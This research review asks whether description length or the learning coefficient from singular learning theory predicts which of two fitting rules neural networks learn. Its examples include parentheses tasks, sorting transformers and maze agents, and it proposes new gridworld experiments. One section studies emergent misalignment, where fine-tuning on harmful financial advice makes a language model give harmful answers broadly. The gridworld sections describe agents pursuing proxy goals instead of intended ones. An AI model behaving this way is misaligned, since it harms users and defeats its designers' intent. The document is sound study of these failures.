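3. Calculate each string's *susceptibility*, which predicts how the average excess loss of the sampled weights changes if the string becomes more common in training. It is minus the covariance, over the sampled weights, between the excess loss and the string's own loss relative to the average. A positive value predicts a higher LLC estimate.
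4. Average the susceptibilities within each group of three networks and find the strings for which the groups differ most.
5. Identify what these strings have in common, generate more of them, and put them into the training set in place of ordinary false strings.
6. Retrain 100 networks on each dataset, with ten initializations and ten data orders.

Step 4 simplifies the exact solution, which inverts a matrix of susceptibilities. If the two groups' susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large overall, the best change is proportional to their difference.

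"Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, are nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They had high susceptibility for Nested networks, so adding them should raise the LLC of Nested. "Almost equal" strings, such as `))(())`, have counts of opening and closing parentheses that differ by two, and a height that is below zero at least as often as above it. They had high susceptibility for Equal-Count networks.

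| Training data | Estimated LLC, compared with the original data | Mean share of excluded strings rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" strings | much higher for Nested, almost the same for Equal-Count | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | lower for both, especially Nested | 49.7% |

All 100 networks trained with extra "almost nested" strings learned Equal-Count. The "almost equal" strings also moved the outcome in the intended direction, but Wang and Murfet had expected them to raise the LLC of Equal-Count, and instead the LLC of Nested fell. They suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may be inaccurate for changes of this size.

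The method worked in a language model too. Wang and Murfet reweighted words in the training text of a model with 3 million weights to promote or suppress its *induction circuit*, a group of attention heads that continues repeated sequences. When they suppressed the relevant words, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. Computing the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the computation used to train the model.

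### What the change in learned rule implies

Adding a set of strings that both rules label correctly removed Nested entirely. Description length alone can't explain this result if both solutions fit the new data equally well, because neither rule's program changed, so their odds should have stayed the same.

A loss gap could also explain this result. Only about 500 in 100,000 randomly generated strings are "almost nested", so they made up about 0.25% of the original training set, compared with about 18% of the modified one. Suppose the Nested networks, which are only approximately nested, misclassify one in ten of these strings. Their error would be 0.025% on the original data and 1.8% on the modified data. Equal-Count would then fit the modified data better, and either explanation would predict a switch to it. An experimenter can check this by measuring the loss of each original network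 on the modified data, then training it further on that data to see whether a gap remains.

By Wang and Murfet's counts, the "almost equal" dataset also has about 8,900 more false strings than true ones. They describe removing 67,100 false strings and adding four copies of each of 19,000 new ones. Networks may therefore be slightly biased toward answering "false", which on the excluded strings counts as following Nested.

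It is also unclear whether the learning coefficient λ changed. If a solution fits every training string exactly, making some strings more common multiplies their terms in the loss by positive constants. The new loss then stays between two fixed multiples of the old one, so the volume of weights below a loss threshold shrinks with the same exponent as the threshold falls. This leaves λ unchanged and alters only the constant in the volume law. Real networks have finite weights and never reach zero loss, so the argument is only approximate for them.

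Estimates of the learning coefficient can still depend on how steep the loss is. Wang and Murfet sampled with nβ = 100 and a localization strength of 500, so a direction in which the loss is cx² contributes c/(2c + 5) to the estimate. If c rises from 1 to 2, the contribution rises from 0.14 to 0.22, although the true value is 1/2 in both cases. Steepness can also affect what a network learns. Doubling c in ten such directions reduces the volume of good weights by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, which is as large an effect as five bits of description length.

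The definition of susceptibility may also help explain the unexpected "almost equal" result. Susceptibility accounts for how the sampled weights respond to new data, but it still measures their loss on the old data. If new data changes the loss of a one-weight model from x² to 1.2x², the average old loss falls by a sixth, so the susceptibility is negative. The LLC on the new data stays at 1/2, because the steeper loss exactly offsets the narrower spread of weights.

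The experiment therefore shows that the shape of the loss around a solution, or a small loss gap, can influence which rule a network learns, but not that λ determines the rule.

### Whether the case separates the accounts

A direct comparison needs an LLC for each rule on the original data. Wang and Murfet plot LLC estimates for 15 three-layer networks, but they discuss how the estimates change without ranking the rules on the original data. Most networks they trained on that data learned Equal-Count. The learning-coefficient account would predict this if Equal-Count had the lower λ. Description length would also predict it if measured with the counting program, but predicts the opposite if measured with the string-editing program or the DNF formula.

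Depth provides a better test. Two-layer networks tended towards Nested, while three-layer networks varied widely, with the largest group close to Equal-Count. A rule's program is the same at every depth, so description length in a fixed language cannot explain the difference unless the loss or the training process also changes with depth. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the training settings. This would be expected if λ matters, since λ depends on the architecture, but testing that explanation requires estimating Δλ at each depth. Li and colleagues have released all 270 networks, so an experimenter could do this at several sampler settings without training new ones.

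Varying the amount of data gives a second test. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses description length to explain why networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as data grow. In its theory, the switch happens only when the complex feature shortens the encoding of the data by more than the feature's own extra length. Equal-Count and Nested encode the training labels equally well, so more strings should not cause a switch. The learning-coefficient account instead predicts that the odds change with n whenever Δλ is not zero.

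There are 6.6 billion nested strings of length 40 alone, which is enough to test this. Li and colleagues used 200,000 distinct strings, five times each. An experimenter could vary n, the number of distinct strings, and repeat smaller sets more often so that every network trains for the same number of steps. Otherwise, the late appearance of Nested in training would look like an effect of n.

### Sorting, where the initial weights decide

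Initialization can have a much larger effect than either complexity measure predicts. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers. Some networks learned a *single-stage* algorithm, which still worked after the researchers removed the second attention layer. Others learned a *two-stage* algorithm, which needed both layers. Only the two-stage networks could sort lists much longer than those in training.

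With an initial weight scale of 0.01 in both layers, 26 of 100 seeds learned the two-stage algorithm. Raising the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to all 100, and raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 reduced it to none. Neither change affects the description length or the λ of either algorithm. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger initial weights learns first and can solve the task before the other layer contributes.

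Which algorithm the network learned also depended on the size of the network and the task. With numbers from 1 to 256, all seeds produced the two-stage algorithm when each number's internal representation had 32 dimensions, but none did at 80. Nearly all seeds produced the single-stage algorithm with numbers up to 64, while most produced the two-stage algorithm with numbers up to 512. Either the learning coefficient or learning speed could explain these shifts.

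Sorting is a less exact test than the parentheses task because the two algorithms don't fit all possible inputs equally well. The single-stage networks fail on lists of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in random order. Lists like these almost never occur in training, but lists with a few close numbers do, and they could create a small difference in loss between the two algorithms.

### Narrow and general misbehavior after fine-tuning

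Language models provide a larger example of two rules that fit the same data. *Emergent misalignment* happens when *fine-tuning*, or further training, on harmful answers in one area makes a model give harmful answers in others. A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice might learn either the narrow rule "give harmful answers about money" or the general rule "give harmful answers".

The general rule has the shorter description because it needs no condition about the topic. λ need not favor the general rule, though, because training never tests the condition, just as no training maze tested the exception for green walls. The description also has to start from the model before fine-tuning. That model already distinguishes financial questions from others, so the condition may add little length.

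Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that models reach the general solution much more easily than the narrow one by measures of efficiency and stability. Which account such measures support depends on their definition:

- Efficiency, if it means output size for a given weight norm, as in the grokking work of Varma and colleagues, supports the weight-norm account rather than either complexity measure.
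- Stability, if it means how little the loss rises when noise disturbs the weights, is closer to the LLC. At one noise level, however, it measures steepness. To learn about λ, the experimenter has to vary the noise. If the noise becomes ten times smaller, the average rise in loss becomes 100 times smaller for the network with loss x² and 10,000 times smaller for the one with loss x⁴.

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes a further problem with measures of steepness, which is that rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes. This rescaling changes neither λ nor program length. The paper also notes that researchers often connect flat minima with the minimum description length principle, but that principle concerns the code length of the parameters, so a stability measure is not evidence about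 program length.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for a narrow solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with 32 billion weights, on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules to try to reach different local minima. They looked for pairs of runs in which the model with the lower training loss also behaved better on general questions. The largest such difference was small and shrank as they tested on more answers. All the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that produce general misbehavior. The search therefore gives no estimate of how the two solutions compare in complexity. To compare them, an experimenter would first have to produce a narrow solution, perhaps by including good answers on other topics during fine-tuning.

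Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned on harmless answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The answers with the most downvotes caused more misalignment, but even those with the most upvotes caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training rather than learning a general harmful rule.

The effect also depends on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in response length. After the researchers equalized the lengths while keeping the meaning, they could repeatedly make models misaligned and then aligned again. A comparison of narrow and general solutions should therefore use harmful and harmless examples of the same length, because otherwise the network may be responding to length instead of harmfulness.

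## Proxy goals in gridworld and maze agents

The mouse that learns to go to the corner instead of the cheese is another case where two rules fit the same training data, though here the agent is trained on rewards rather than labels. Researchers studied such agents for several years before anyone estimated a learning coefficient for one, so the early experiments show which goals agents learn but not how complex those goals are.

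### The first demonstrations

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in trained agents. In CoinRun, a platform game, the player starts at the left and earns a reward by touching a coin. They put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents still dodged the enemies but mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this behavior.

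*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which a smaller change to the coin's position during training was enough for agents to later find coins anywhere in a level. These agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level.

Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse in a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the trained mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and enlarged the region step by step. The mouse found the cheese more often as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

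In a third game, the agent may have learned a proxy goal for a reason other than simplicity. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy goal may be easier to learn because it uses simpler features, or because it is *denser*, meaning that the agent achieves it more often and so gets more frequent feedback. Neither description length nor λ measures density.

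The CoinRun agents also had two outputs that learned different proxies. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues made this wall passable, the actor kept moving right through it in all 114 runs that reached it. An experimenter measuring the complexity of the goal therefore has to specify whether it is the actor's or the critic's, or use a training method without a critic.

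### How many levels it takes to learn the intended goal

Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share of "distinguishing" levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal can cost reward, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They used shares from 0.001% to 10%, as well as 0% and 100%, then tested each agent on distinguishing levels only. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, the agents needed the following shares to learn the intended goal:

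| Task | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Keys and chests | collect keys | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the dish | about 1% |

In the last task, the cheese lies on a dish in ordinary levels and apart from it in distinguishing levels. "Reach the dish" and "reach the cheese" differ by one word, so their description lengths are almost the same. If the network receives the two objects in the same form, the two goals should also have about equal learning coefficients. A corner-seeking mouse can ignore the cheese, so the corner proxy should have a larger simplicity advantage than the dish proxy. The lower threshold for the dish fits both the description-length and learning-coefficient accounts.

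Neither measure predicts the size of the thresholds. The intended goal should win once the number of episodes, times the share of distinguishing levels, times the proxy's regret per distinguishing level, exceeds the proxy's simplicity advantage. Suppose an agent trains on a million episodes and the proxy loses 0.5 reward on each distinguishing level. If the proxy's advantage is 48 bits, the corner's lead in the first small language described earlier, the intended goal should win above a share of about 0.007%. If Δλ is 200, it should win above about 0.6%. The mouse needed about 10%. As in the in-context learning experiments, each episode seems to count for much less in training than in the formula.

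Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual agents in one maze with the cheese in many positions. As the share of distinguishing levels grew, the agent reached the cheese from a larger part of the maze. A score that sorts agents into "corner" and "cheese" does not capture these intermediate policies.

They mainly aimed to prevent goal misgeneralization, so they tested training methods that find levels where the agent's regret is high and replay them more often. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all these methods produced cheese-seeking agents when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. Such methods would spoil a comparison of complexity measures, because they change the mixture of levels during training and the learning coefficient λ depends on that mixture.

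### Singular learning theory for agents

The free energy formula was first proved for independent examples, which an agent's experience doesn't provide. Elliott and colleagues adapted the theory in four steps:

1. Treat each episode as one example, with a regret g measured against the best return available from its starting position.
2. Convert regret into probability. An episode with regret g has likelihood e^(−g), so low regret plays the role of a good fit. This follows an established correspondence between optimal control and prediction.
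3. Correct for the policy that produced the episode. Earlier versions of the agent generated the data, so each episode gets a weight, which is the probability that the candidate policy takes the same actions divided by the probability that the earlier policy took them. If the earlier policy chose each of ten moves with probability 0.5 and the candidate chooses each with probability 0.6, the weight is 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2. The probabilities that belong to the environment cancel, so the learner doesn't need to know them.
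4. Average the weighted regrets over n episodes to get Gₙ(w), and define the posterior as the prior times exp(−n·Gₙ(w)).

They then proved the free energy formula for this posterior. The proof requires every possible episode to have a regret of zero or more. In a random environment, a lucky episode can return more than the best policy earns on average, which makes its regret negative. They therefore limited the theorem to environments without randomness.

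### The open grid and its phases

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a simplified version of cheese in the corner. The grid is 13 by 13 including its border walls, which leaves 11 by 11 squares for the mouse and the cheese. The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers and no critic. Its input has three channels, for walls, mouse and cheese. Reaching the cheese on move T earns γ^(T−1), where γ is the *discount rate*, so with γ = 0.98 a ten-move path earns 0.83. As before, the mixing parameter α is the fraction of episodes with the cheese placed at random.

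The agents passed through a series of stable policies, which Elliott and colleagues call phases, with rapid changes between them. They estimated the LLC in 25 independent networks trained at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98:

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move up or left with equal probability, whatever the state | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2b | take a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
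| 3 | take a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

They also defined a phase 2a, in which the mouse takes a shortest path to the corner and ignores the cheese. In phase 2c, which appeared occasionally, the mouse behaves optimally only when the cheese is on one side of it.

At each phase change, regret fell sharply and the LLC rose sharply, as the theory predicts. Whether agents skipped phase 2 depended on α and γ. At γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6 or 0.7, every agent went straight from phase 1 to phase 3, but at γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, only some did.

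The LLC rises whenever regret falls, but it appears to measure more than regret. Elliott and colleagues rejected a linear relationship between the two (p ≈ 0.0001, 23 runs), though three points off a straight line can still lie on a smooth curve. Better evidence comes from phase 3, where the LLC declined gradually in every run although the policy and the regret barely changed. The weight norm can't explain the steps either, since it rose steadily throughout training.

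The sampler settings also make the LLC estimates harder to interpret. With nβ = 1,000 and a localization strength of 200, a direction in which the regret is cx² contributes 0.45 for c = 1 and 0.25 for c = 0.1, rather than 1/2 in both cases. The estimated LLC could therefore have risen partly because the regret became steeper around the weights.

### When a simpler, worse policy wins

By the free energy formula, the posterior prefers a simpler policy with higher regret as long as

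Δλ > (n / ln n) · ΔG,

where ΔG is the regret gap and Δλ is how much higher the better policy's learning coefficient is. This is the equation for the critical sample size n* written as an inequality. Elliott and colleagues draw a general conclusion from it. Training with finite data can stop at a policy that is simple but not what the designer wanted, and more optimization at the same sample size won't fix it.

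They plot the regret but don't list the gap between phases 2b and 3, which can be calculated from the reward rule. A mouse in phase 2b finds the cheese if the cheese is in the corner, directly above the mouse, directly to its left, or both above and to its left. With random placement, the cheese is elsewhere in 71% of cases. The mouse then earns nothing, while the best policy earns 0.88 on average at γ = 0.98. The gap is 0.71 · 0.88 ≈ 0.62 per random placement, or ΔG ≈ 0.37 at α = 0.6.

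The estimated Δλ is 328.7 − 126.2 = 202.5, so the inequality holds while n/ln n is below about 542, or up to about 4,600 episodes. Under description length, a 48-bit advantage for the corner would last only about 90 episodes.

The agents saw far more than that. Each weight update used 9,600 episodes, so both accounts predict that the corner policy loses its advantage within the first update. In the run that Elliott and colleagues show in detail, the agent was still in phase 2b at update 2,000, after about 19 million episodes. The inequality would hold at that point only if Δλ exceeded 400,000, but the layer sizes they give add up to about 197,000 weights, and λ can't exceed half of that. The formula gives the observed time only if one episode counts as about 1/4,200 of an example. The theory doesn't fix that number in advance, and Elliott and colleagues predicted only the order of the phases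 and the direction in which the LLC changes.

The unknown factor cancels if one compares how the switch moves when the regret gap changes, but here the results run against the formula. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of updates that agents needed to go from phase 1 to phase 2b as

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ),

which explains 99% of the variation. The time increases with α. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 adds about 200 updates. A rough calculation at γ = 0.98 shows that the regret gap between these phases also grows, from about 0.12 to 0.15, because a mouse that moves up or left at random usually misses a cheese that isn't in the corner. The larger gap should bring the switch forward, not delay it. By their own argument, the solutions themselves don't change with α between 0 and 1, so a change in λ is not a ready explanation.

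Changing the discount rate gives a similar result. At α = 0.4, raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 shrinks the gap by about a fifth, which should delay the switch by roughly a quarter, but the fitted switch time rises from about 600 to 1,600 updates. How fast the network can learn each policy probably matters more here than Δλ/ΔG.

Phase 2b may also fail the earlier condition that each solution be a local minimum. The mouse never moves right in phase 2b, so it earns no reward when the cheese is one square to its right. If it moved right with a small probability p, it would earn about p. If a network can make this change only on such levels, it can lower its regret in small steps, and the corner policy is only a plateau that training leaves slowly. At α = 0 such levels never occur, so this problem does not arise.

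### The comparison missing at α = 0

Training at α = 0 gives the equal-loss test, and none of these studies ran it with both complexities measured.

Elliott and colleagues re-estimated the LLCs of networks trained at other values of α, using only α = 0 levels. The change from phase 2b to phase 3 often appeared as a spike or a bend in the LLC curve, although regret at α = 0 was zero on both sides. These estimates varied much more, within and between runs, than those at the training value of α. The paper reports no average for each phase at α = 0, so it is still unclear which goal has the lower LLC there. The averages at α = 0.6 don't answer this, because they describe how far the weights can vary while the agent also deals with cheese in other places.

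The twelve settings for which they report phase changes all have α between 0.4 and 0.7. There is no count of how many seeds lead to each goal at α = 0 as n varies, although the two accounts predict different counts.

None of these studies measured the description length of a goal either. Langosco and colleagues computed something related in a small gridworld. To decide whether a path looks goal-directed, they compared its probability under a mixture of goal-seeking agents with its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. For a mouse that returned to the old goal location, the negative log probability of the path was 14.1 under the goal-seeking mixture and 30 under the other. These are code lengths for the path, and they show that the mouse was pursuing some goal. The candidate goals were single squares and did not include "wherever the cheese is", so the method can't compare that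 goal's description length with that of "the corner".

As built, the open grid doesn't separate the two accounts. The corner goal has both the lower LLC at α = 0.6 and the shorter program in the first of the two small languages described earlier, so an agent that learns it supports both accounts. In the second language the cheese goal has the shorter program, so an experimenter who chose the language after seeing the agents could count the same outcome against description length.

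### Color, shape and the seed

Some proxies differ in which features the agent looks for rather than where it goes. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. One could conclude that color is simpler than shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on a smaller version of this task and found a narrower explanation. Their maze was 5 by 5 with no dead ends, and training took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find the yellow line using either one.

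Of 100 agents that differed only in their training seed, most chose the yellow gem over a red line, as before. When the line was green, many of the same agents chose the line. An agent that detects yellow through the green channel responds to a green line in the same way, so it appears to prefer shape. With black backgrounds instead of textured ones, the agents split about evenly between a red and a green line, and many had no strong preference.

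This even split is a useful check on both accounts, which predict about equal shares, with the seed determining which color each agent prefers. "Look for red" and "look for green" have the same description length, and their learning coefficients should also be close on a black background. The symmetry isn't exact, because only the agents that preferred red lost some of their skill in this test.

The channel only partly explained the agents' choices. An agent's choice between green and red lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line with an R² of only 0.56. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

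Rare outcomes also depend on the seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three grids. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. If the solutions found across seeds followed the prior 2^(−K), a solution nine bits longer than the usual one would appear about once in 512 runs. An experiment with 15 seeds per setting would probably miss such a solution and couldn't measure its share.

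*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference. Its agents learned to reach an object of one color and shape in an 8 by 8 maze, then chose between pairs of other objects, and shape influenced their choices more than color did. The two studies differ in image size, mazes and colors, so whether color is simpler than shape can't depend on the goals alone. We would expect this reversal if λ matters, but differences in learning speed would also produce it.

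Most of their 108 agents trained in two stages, with a different goal object in each. Features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second stage. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agents' final preferences. Neither a description length nor a Bayesian posterior depends on the order of the data. A comparison of the two accounts should therefore use only agents trained from scratch on a single mixture of levels.

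Brown and Young predicted preferences in new environments by simulating a few hidden variables that change during training according to the reward. Their model accounts for how similar the features are but not for complexity, and it is a reasonable baseline for any complexity measure to beat.

### Proposal: four colored corners

The two gridworlds below are proposals, and no results exist for them. In each, the rule with the shorter description should have the higher learning coefficient (λ). The claims about λ are expectations that the experimenter should check with pilot networks before the main runs.

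The first proposal changes the open grid only by placing the cheese in any one of the four corners and coloring the border walls to show which. The experimenter assigns one color to each corner at random and keeps the assignment fixed. A mouse can seek the cheese, or ignore it and go to the corner that the color indicates. Both policies are optimal in every training level.

The color rule has a longer description than the cheese rule. In a language of up to 32 symbols at five bits each, the rule for going to the top-left corner is still "if row > 0 up else left", which is seven symbols. The color rule needs four such pieces and three tests of the color, for a total of 37 symbols, or 185 bits. The cheese rule needs 19 symbols, or 95 bits. Adding the symbols "toward" and "cheese" shortens the cheese rule to 10 bits. The cheese rule is therefore shorter in both languages, although the two languages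 order the rules differently for the original grid.

The color rule should nevertheless have the lower λ, because for a given color the mouse only has to move in two fixed directions until it reaches a wall, and it never compares its position with the cheese's. The LLCs of phases 2b and 3 also suggest this, but they come from α = 0.6. The pilot should train some networks with the cheese anywhere and the colors random, and others with the cheese hidden. It should then estimate both groups' LLCs on the four-corner levels, where both have almost no regret.

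If description length determines the outcome, nearly all agents should seek the cheese, however many episodes they train on. If λ determines the outcome, nearly all should follow the color, and that share should grow with n. If both matter, a Δλ of 10 would outweigh the 90 bits after about 2⁹ = 512 episodes, counting episodes as the formula does.

Test levels with the cheese away from the corners distinguish the two rules. The mouse could also follow a third rule, using the cheese only as a signal for which of four corners to go to. Levels with the cheese in a corner that the color doesn't indicate will reveal this rule.

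### Proposal: a path or a sign

The second proposal uses a rule with repeated steps. The agent moves on an open grid, with an invisible reward in one of the two top corners. Beside the grid, the agent sees two pictures. One is a small maze with two dots, and the reward is on the left if a path connects the dots and on the right if not. The other is a sign, one of 200 black-and-white patterns of 3 by 3 squares. The experimenter tosses a coin for each sign to decide whether it means left or right, and trains the agent only on levels where the maze and the sign agree.

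A program for the maze rule marks one dot, keeps marking free squares next to marked ones until nothing changes, and checks whether the other dot is marked. This takes about 14 symbols, or 70 bits at five bits each. A program for the sign rule has to reproduce 200 coin tosses. If the experimenter fixes the language before tossing the coins, the chance that some program shorter than 190 bits does this is below one in a thousand. The maze program is then at least 120 bits shorter, unless the language makes the marking procedure very long.

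A feedforward network has to carry out the marking steps in successive layers, each with its own weights. A larger maze picture needs more steps, which should raise λ without changing the program. The sign rule fixes one left-or-right choice per sign, and each choice adds at most about 1/2 to λ, for a total of at most about 100 across all 200 signs. If the pilot shows that the maze rule's LLC isn't higher than the sign rule's, the experimenter can enlarge the maze picture or use fewer signs. Removing a sign shortens the sign rule's description by about one bit and lowers the upper bound on its λ by 1/2.

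| Proposed gridworld | If description length decides | If the learning coefficient decides |
|---|---|---|
| Four colored corners | seeks the cheese, at any n | follows the wall color, more often as n grows |
| Path or sign | follows the maze picture, at any n | follows the sign, more often as n grows |

Agents may also follow the signs because the sign rule is faster to learn, regardless of its λ. To check this, the experimenter can start half of the agents from networks that already use the maze picture and see whether those agents switch to the signs as training continues.

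An easier check in the colored-corner grid is to feed the network several copies of the cheese channel. Only the sum of the weights on the copies affects the output, so λ stays the same. Description length barely changes, because a program can read one copy and ignore the rest. However, the copies make the network learn about the cheese faster. If they change the share of cheese-seeking agents by much, learning speed has a large effect on the outcome, and the experimenter should keep learning speed the same for both rules before comparing the two accounts.

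Some agents will probably use both cues, as many did with the red and green grids. Such a rule needs both programs and both sets of weights, so both measures should rate it as more complex than a rule that uses one cue. If most agents learn the combined rule anyway, neither measure will have predicted what they learned.

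## What a result would show, given how networks are trained

Both predictions describe an ideal Bayesian learner. Gradient descent instead starts from one random setting of the weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss. Levine notes that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

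A theorem establishes the posterior's λ log n penalty, given certain conditions and enough data, so an experiment that samples the posterior correctly can't refute it. A mismatch would mean that the estimate of Δλ was wrong, the losses weren't equal, or n was too small. Description length has no such theorem for ordinary networks. An experiment that counts how many training seeds learn each goal tests both a claim about the posterior and the claim that trained networks follow it. If the prediction fails, the experimenter needs a way to tell which claim is wrong.

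### Solutions the posterior prefers and solutions training visits

In the toy model of superposition, a small network that compresses six inputs into two dimensions, the posterior switches from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples. Chen and colleagues also trained this network with stochastic gradient descent, always on 1,000 examples. In one set of runs, they started it close to a square solution, so that it would pass through several solutions, and trained for 4,500 passes over the data. In another, they started 400 runs from weights sampled from the posterior for 100 examples and trained for 5,000 passes.

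Training passed through the same kinds of solution that dominate the posterior. The loss stayed level for long stretches, at the values Chen and colleagues had calculated for squares and pentagons, then dropped suddenly, and the estimated LLC rose at each drop. Only about a quarter of the 30 seeds in the first set of runs had such a drop.

The sequence of solutions matched the posterior less well. The longest sequence went from squares to the pentagon and then to the pentagon variant with a positive bias. Chen and colleagues never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although by their free energy formula the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon at 1,000 examples. They suggest that the two solutions may lie far apart, that a region of high loss may separate them, or that the move is possible but very unlikely at any one step.

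Gradient descent moved to the pentagon variant even though, at 1,000 examples, the formula still makes the plain pentagon about 30 times as probable under the posterior. It moved because the variant has a lower loss and nothing in the update rule penalizes a higher λ. Both odds use the expected loss, so the odds for a particular dataset would be somewhat different.

Chen and colleagues proposed the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior switches between the same two solutions at some sample size n. For the move from one kind of square to the pentagon, they calculate a critical sample size of about 380. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the moves they saw. It was inconclusive for those two, where the posterior's switch would occur at very small n. Training need not make every switch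 that the posterior makes, or make it at the same n. An experimenter can use the hypothesis to predict the order of solutions during training, but not which solution a network will end in.

### Boolean functions, where the prior predicted the outcome

The match was much better in a study by Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They trained networks with ten layers of 40 units on Boolean functions of seven inputs, and predicted the outcome without using gradient descent:

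1. Draw random weights 100 million times and record which function each network computes. This gives the *prior over functions*, the probability that an untrained network computes a given function.
2. Group the functions by the Lempel–Ziv complexity of their truth tables, and add up the prior probability of each group.
3. In each group, find the five functions that make the fewest errors compared with the target function. Calculate how likely they are to fit m random training examples. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples with probability 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%.
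4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3. This predicts how often training should produce functions of each complexity.

They then trained networks from 1,000 random initializations and stopped each one when it first labeled all its training examples correctly. The predictions captured the main trends for three target functions and several training set sizes. Using one or 50 functions in step 3, instead of five, made little difference.

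They also weakened the prior's preference for simple functions by widening the spread of the initial weights in tanh networks. At a spread of 8 instead of 1, networks usually learned functions more complex than the target and generalized worse. The calculation also predicted this. In ReLU networks, the spread had almost no effect on the prior, so this method works only for some architectures.

An earlier study by Mingard, Valle-Pérez and others found a similar match on image and film-review data, using several architectures. They say that the match holds to first order and that tuning the training settings can cause smaller deviations. The probabilities in their prior span about 38 orders of magnitude, so a prediction can look very accurate on that scale and still be wrong by a factor of ten. In the earlier example with equal losses, the two accounts differ by only a factor of ten at 100,000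 examples.

The study is also better evidence for the posterior than for description length. The prior fell roughly as 2^(−K), as description length predicts, but the set-up ruled out a λ log n penalty. Mingard and colleagues counted a network as fitting the data if its labels were right after rounding. The weights that give the right labels fill a region whose volume stays positive as the tolerated error goes to zero, so λ = 0 for every function in the volume law. The odds between two functions that fit the data therefore depend only on their prior probabilities.

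The learning coefficient can affect which goal a network is likely to learn only if training continues to reward greater precision after the network gets the labels right. An experimenter should therefore record which solution each network has learned when it first fits the data and again after much longer training.

### Newer evidence on the match

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) think training probably does not sample from the posterior. Langevin dynamics, the sampler behind the LLC estimates, does so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary gradient descent also distributes its results differently from the posterior within a single region of low loss. They endorse the weaker claim that the probability of ending in a region is proportional to the prior volume of the basin around it. In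 support, they found that networks that overfit and generalize badly occupy smaller volumes of weight space. They also cite Chiang and colleagues, who drew random weights until a network fit the training data and found that, on very simple tasks, it generalized about as well as a trained one.

Their method estimates the volume itself, including the constant that λ leaves out, but the numbers are too large for it to predict the odds between two solutions. They estimate the probability of randomly drawing a network that behaves like the trained Pythia 31M language model as one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. Odds of 32 to 1 correspond to a difference of five bits, so the estimates would have to be accurate to a few parts in a billion.

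*Almost Bayesian* compares the two distributions directly. The researchers trained many identical networks on a simple two-class dataset and grouped the learned solutions into clusters. Gradient descent favored one cluster more than Langevin sampling did. After an adjustment for how easily gradient descent can reach each region, the two distributions nearly matched. But the adjustment depends on a length scale that the researchers chose to make their theory fit the gradient-descent results, so the unadjusted mismatch is more relevant to an experimenter who wants to count seeds.

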